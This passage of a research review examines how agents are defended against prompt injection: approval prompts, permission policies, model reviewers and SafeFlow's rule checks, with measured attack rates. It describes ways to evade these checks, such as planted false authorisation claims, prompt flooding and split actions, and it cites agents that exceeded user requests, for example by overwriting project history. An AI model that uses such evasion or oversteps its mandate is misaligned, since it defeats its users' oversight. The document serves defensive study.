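The testers worked in a special environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with a model reviewer by default. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. If users refused injected calls at the same rate, asking them about the hidden eleventh chore would stop it only about one time in seven.

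*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers were most likely to do this for access to the internet and connected tools, which is also how an agent reads strangers' text and sends data out. Of the developers who knew of a security incident, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Those who knew of an incident may use agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for usage.

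Some approval prompts give users little to examine. Of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses, 31 involve such approvals. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. What approvers see can greatly affect whether they catch an attack. When *Approve What, Exactly?* showed 15 language models the actual call instead of the agent's description, the share of attacks they caught rose from 30% to 98%. The paper did not test people.

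Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. In Anthropic's data, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often be objecting to the approach rather than spotting a danger, but the difference suggests they at least read the plans. This supports asking a user to approve the ten chores as one list of exact calls.

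### Can users decide in advance?

An attacker can't choose when a user makes a decision if the user has already made it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another left the decisions to a model. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

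The group with rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, users had approved 133 when asked.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but in this case people didn't decide more carefully with fewer prompts. The excessive actions came from the agent itself, not from an attacker, so the experiment measures how well people supervise an agent but not how well they resist deception.

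Kolluri and colleagues' Prudentia also keeps the model from deciding when to ask for approval, but it does so with label checks, so an attacker can't suppress the prompt for a blocked call. An attacker could still cause extra prompts, for example with a ticket that leads the agent to request many harmless but blocked actions before a harmful one. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers might manipulate what a prompt displays. They suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter, but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

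### What a model reviewer reads

A model doesn't tire over a long session. In Anthropic's test, the model reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the rate stayed the same regardless of how many prompts came before. But an attacker may be able to influence a model through the text it reads.

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. A manipulated agent might claim in its explanations that the user had already approved the action. When Anthropic included tool results and explanations, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request.

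This protection limits what the reviewer can check. If the staff member asked for a refund without giving an order number, the reviewer couldn't determine whether the number in the call came from the company's records or from the ticket. The attacker also keeps some influence, because a model that has read the ticket chooses the call's arguments. Planted text can also reach a reviewer that treats a compaction summary as the user's words.

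Codex's reviewer sees relevant tool results and can make read-only checks. It could therefore look up where the order number came from, but it might also read the ticket's false claim that a manager approved the refund. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data, and 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They considered many of the missed cases not serious.

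The same reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. Approval rates alone are therefore a poor measure of how carefully anyone is reviewing.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. But the average rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09% without a reviewer, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of that result. The evaluators had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer.

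Anthropic's reviewer did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if a staff member writes "sort this customer out", it could be unclear whether they have approved a refund.

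The strengthened reviewer missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote for Anthropic. An attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of getting one through, so a limit on attempts is sensible. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, but people did much worse than the reviewer in Anthropic's own test.

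Under strict label rules, neither reviewer can produce a trusted verdict, because Codex's reads untrusted tool results and Anthropic's reads calls that a tainted model chose. A company that lets such a verdict unblock a refund is endorsing the verdict. With that endorsement, APPA can accept a model as an authority, because each verdict still covers only one call within the model's mandate.

### SafeFlow's fixed conditions

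A fixed rule can't get tired, and an attacker can't persuade it. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, apply such rules to teams of agents. Their system holds back irreversible actions, such as external messages and destructive writes, until it has assembled a record of the whole workflow. It then releases an action only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The assigned task requires the action.
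2. The task authorises the action's target.
3. The steps leading to the action match no forbidden pattern, such as a password reaching an external message.

A model's explanation can't clear taint by itself. If a model assigns a label that isn't on the approved list, SafeFlow rejects it and keeps any associated irreversible action on hold. SafeFlow also waits for the full record, so an attacker gains little by splitting a harmful action into steps that each look harmless.

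The attacker therefore has little control over the question or its timing, but can still influence the evidence. The rules operate on records that language models produce when they label the original request, plan the work and reconstruct what each agent was doing. Dai and colleagues tested this weakness by planting text in material the models read. A false claim of authorisation raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%, the largest increase among the three kinds of text they tried. Attacks that hid the source of the data, divided the work among agents or disguised the target succeeded 21% to 25% of the time.

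Without a defence, 69.3% of the attacks succeeded, so SafeFlow still helped considerably. The tests include harmful requests as well as planted text, so the rates aren't comparable with those for the two model reviewers. Some failures came from gaps in the record. If nothing in the record connects reading a secret file with sending a later email, the rules treat them as unrelated. If authorisation details are missing, a legitimate action stays on hold.

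SafeFlow's conditions would probably block the support agent's refund if the planner had read the ticket, because they forbid untrusted content from reaching a planner. The company could write a narrower rule that relies only on evidence the ticket's author can't change, such as payment records that show a double charge. The rule could also require that the staff member's own message names the customer and that nobody has refunded the charge yet.

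Such a rule covers only the cases the company anticipated. A goodwill refund for a badly handled complaint involves no duplicate charge, so a manager would still have to decide. The manager could decide more reliably if the approval prompt showed the exact refund, the staff member's original words and the customer's payment history, with anything from the ticket marked as untrusted.
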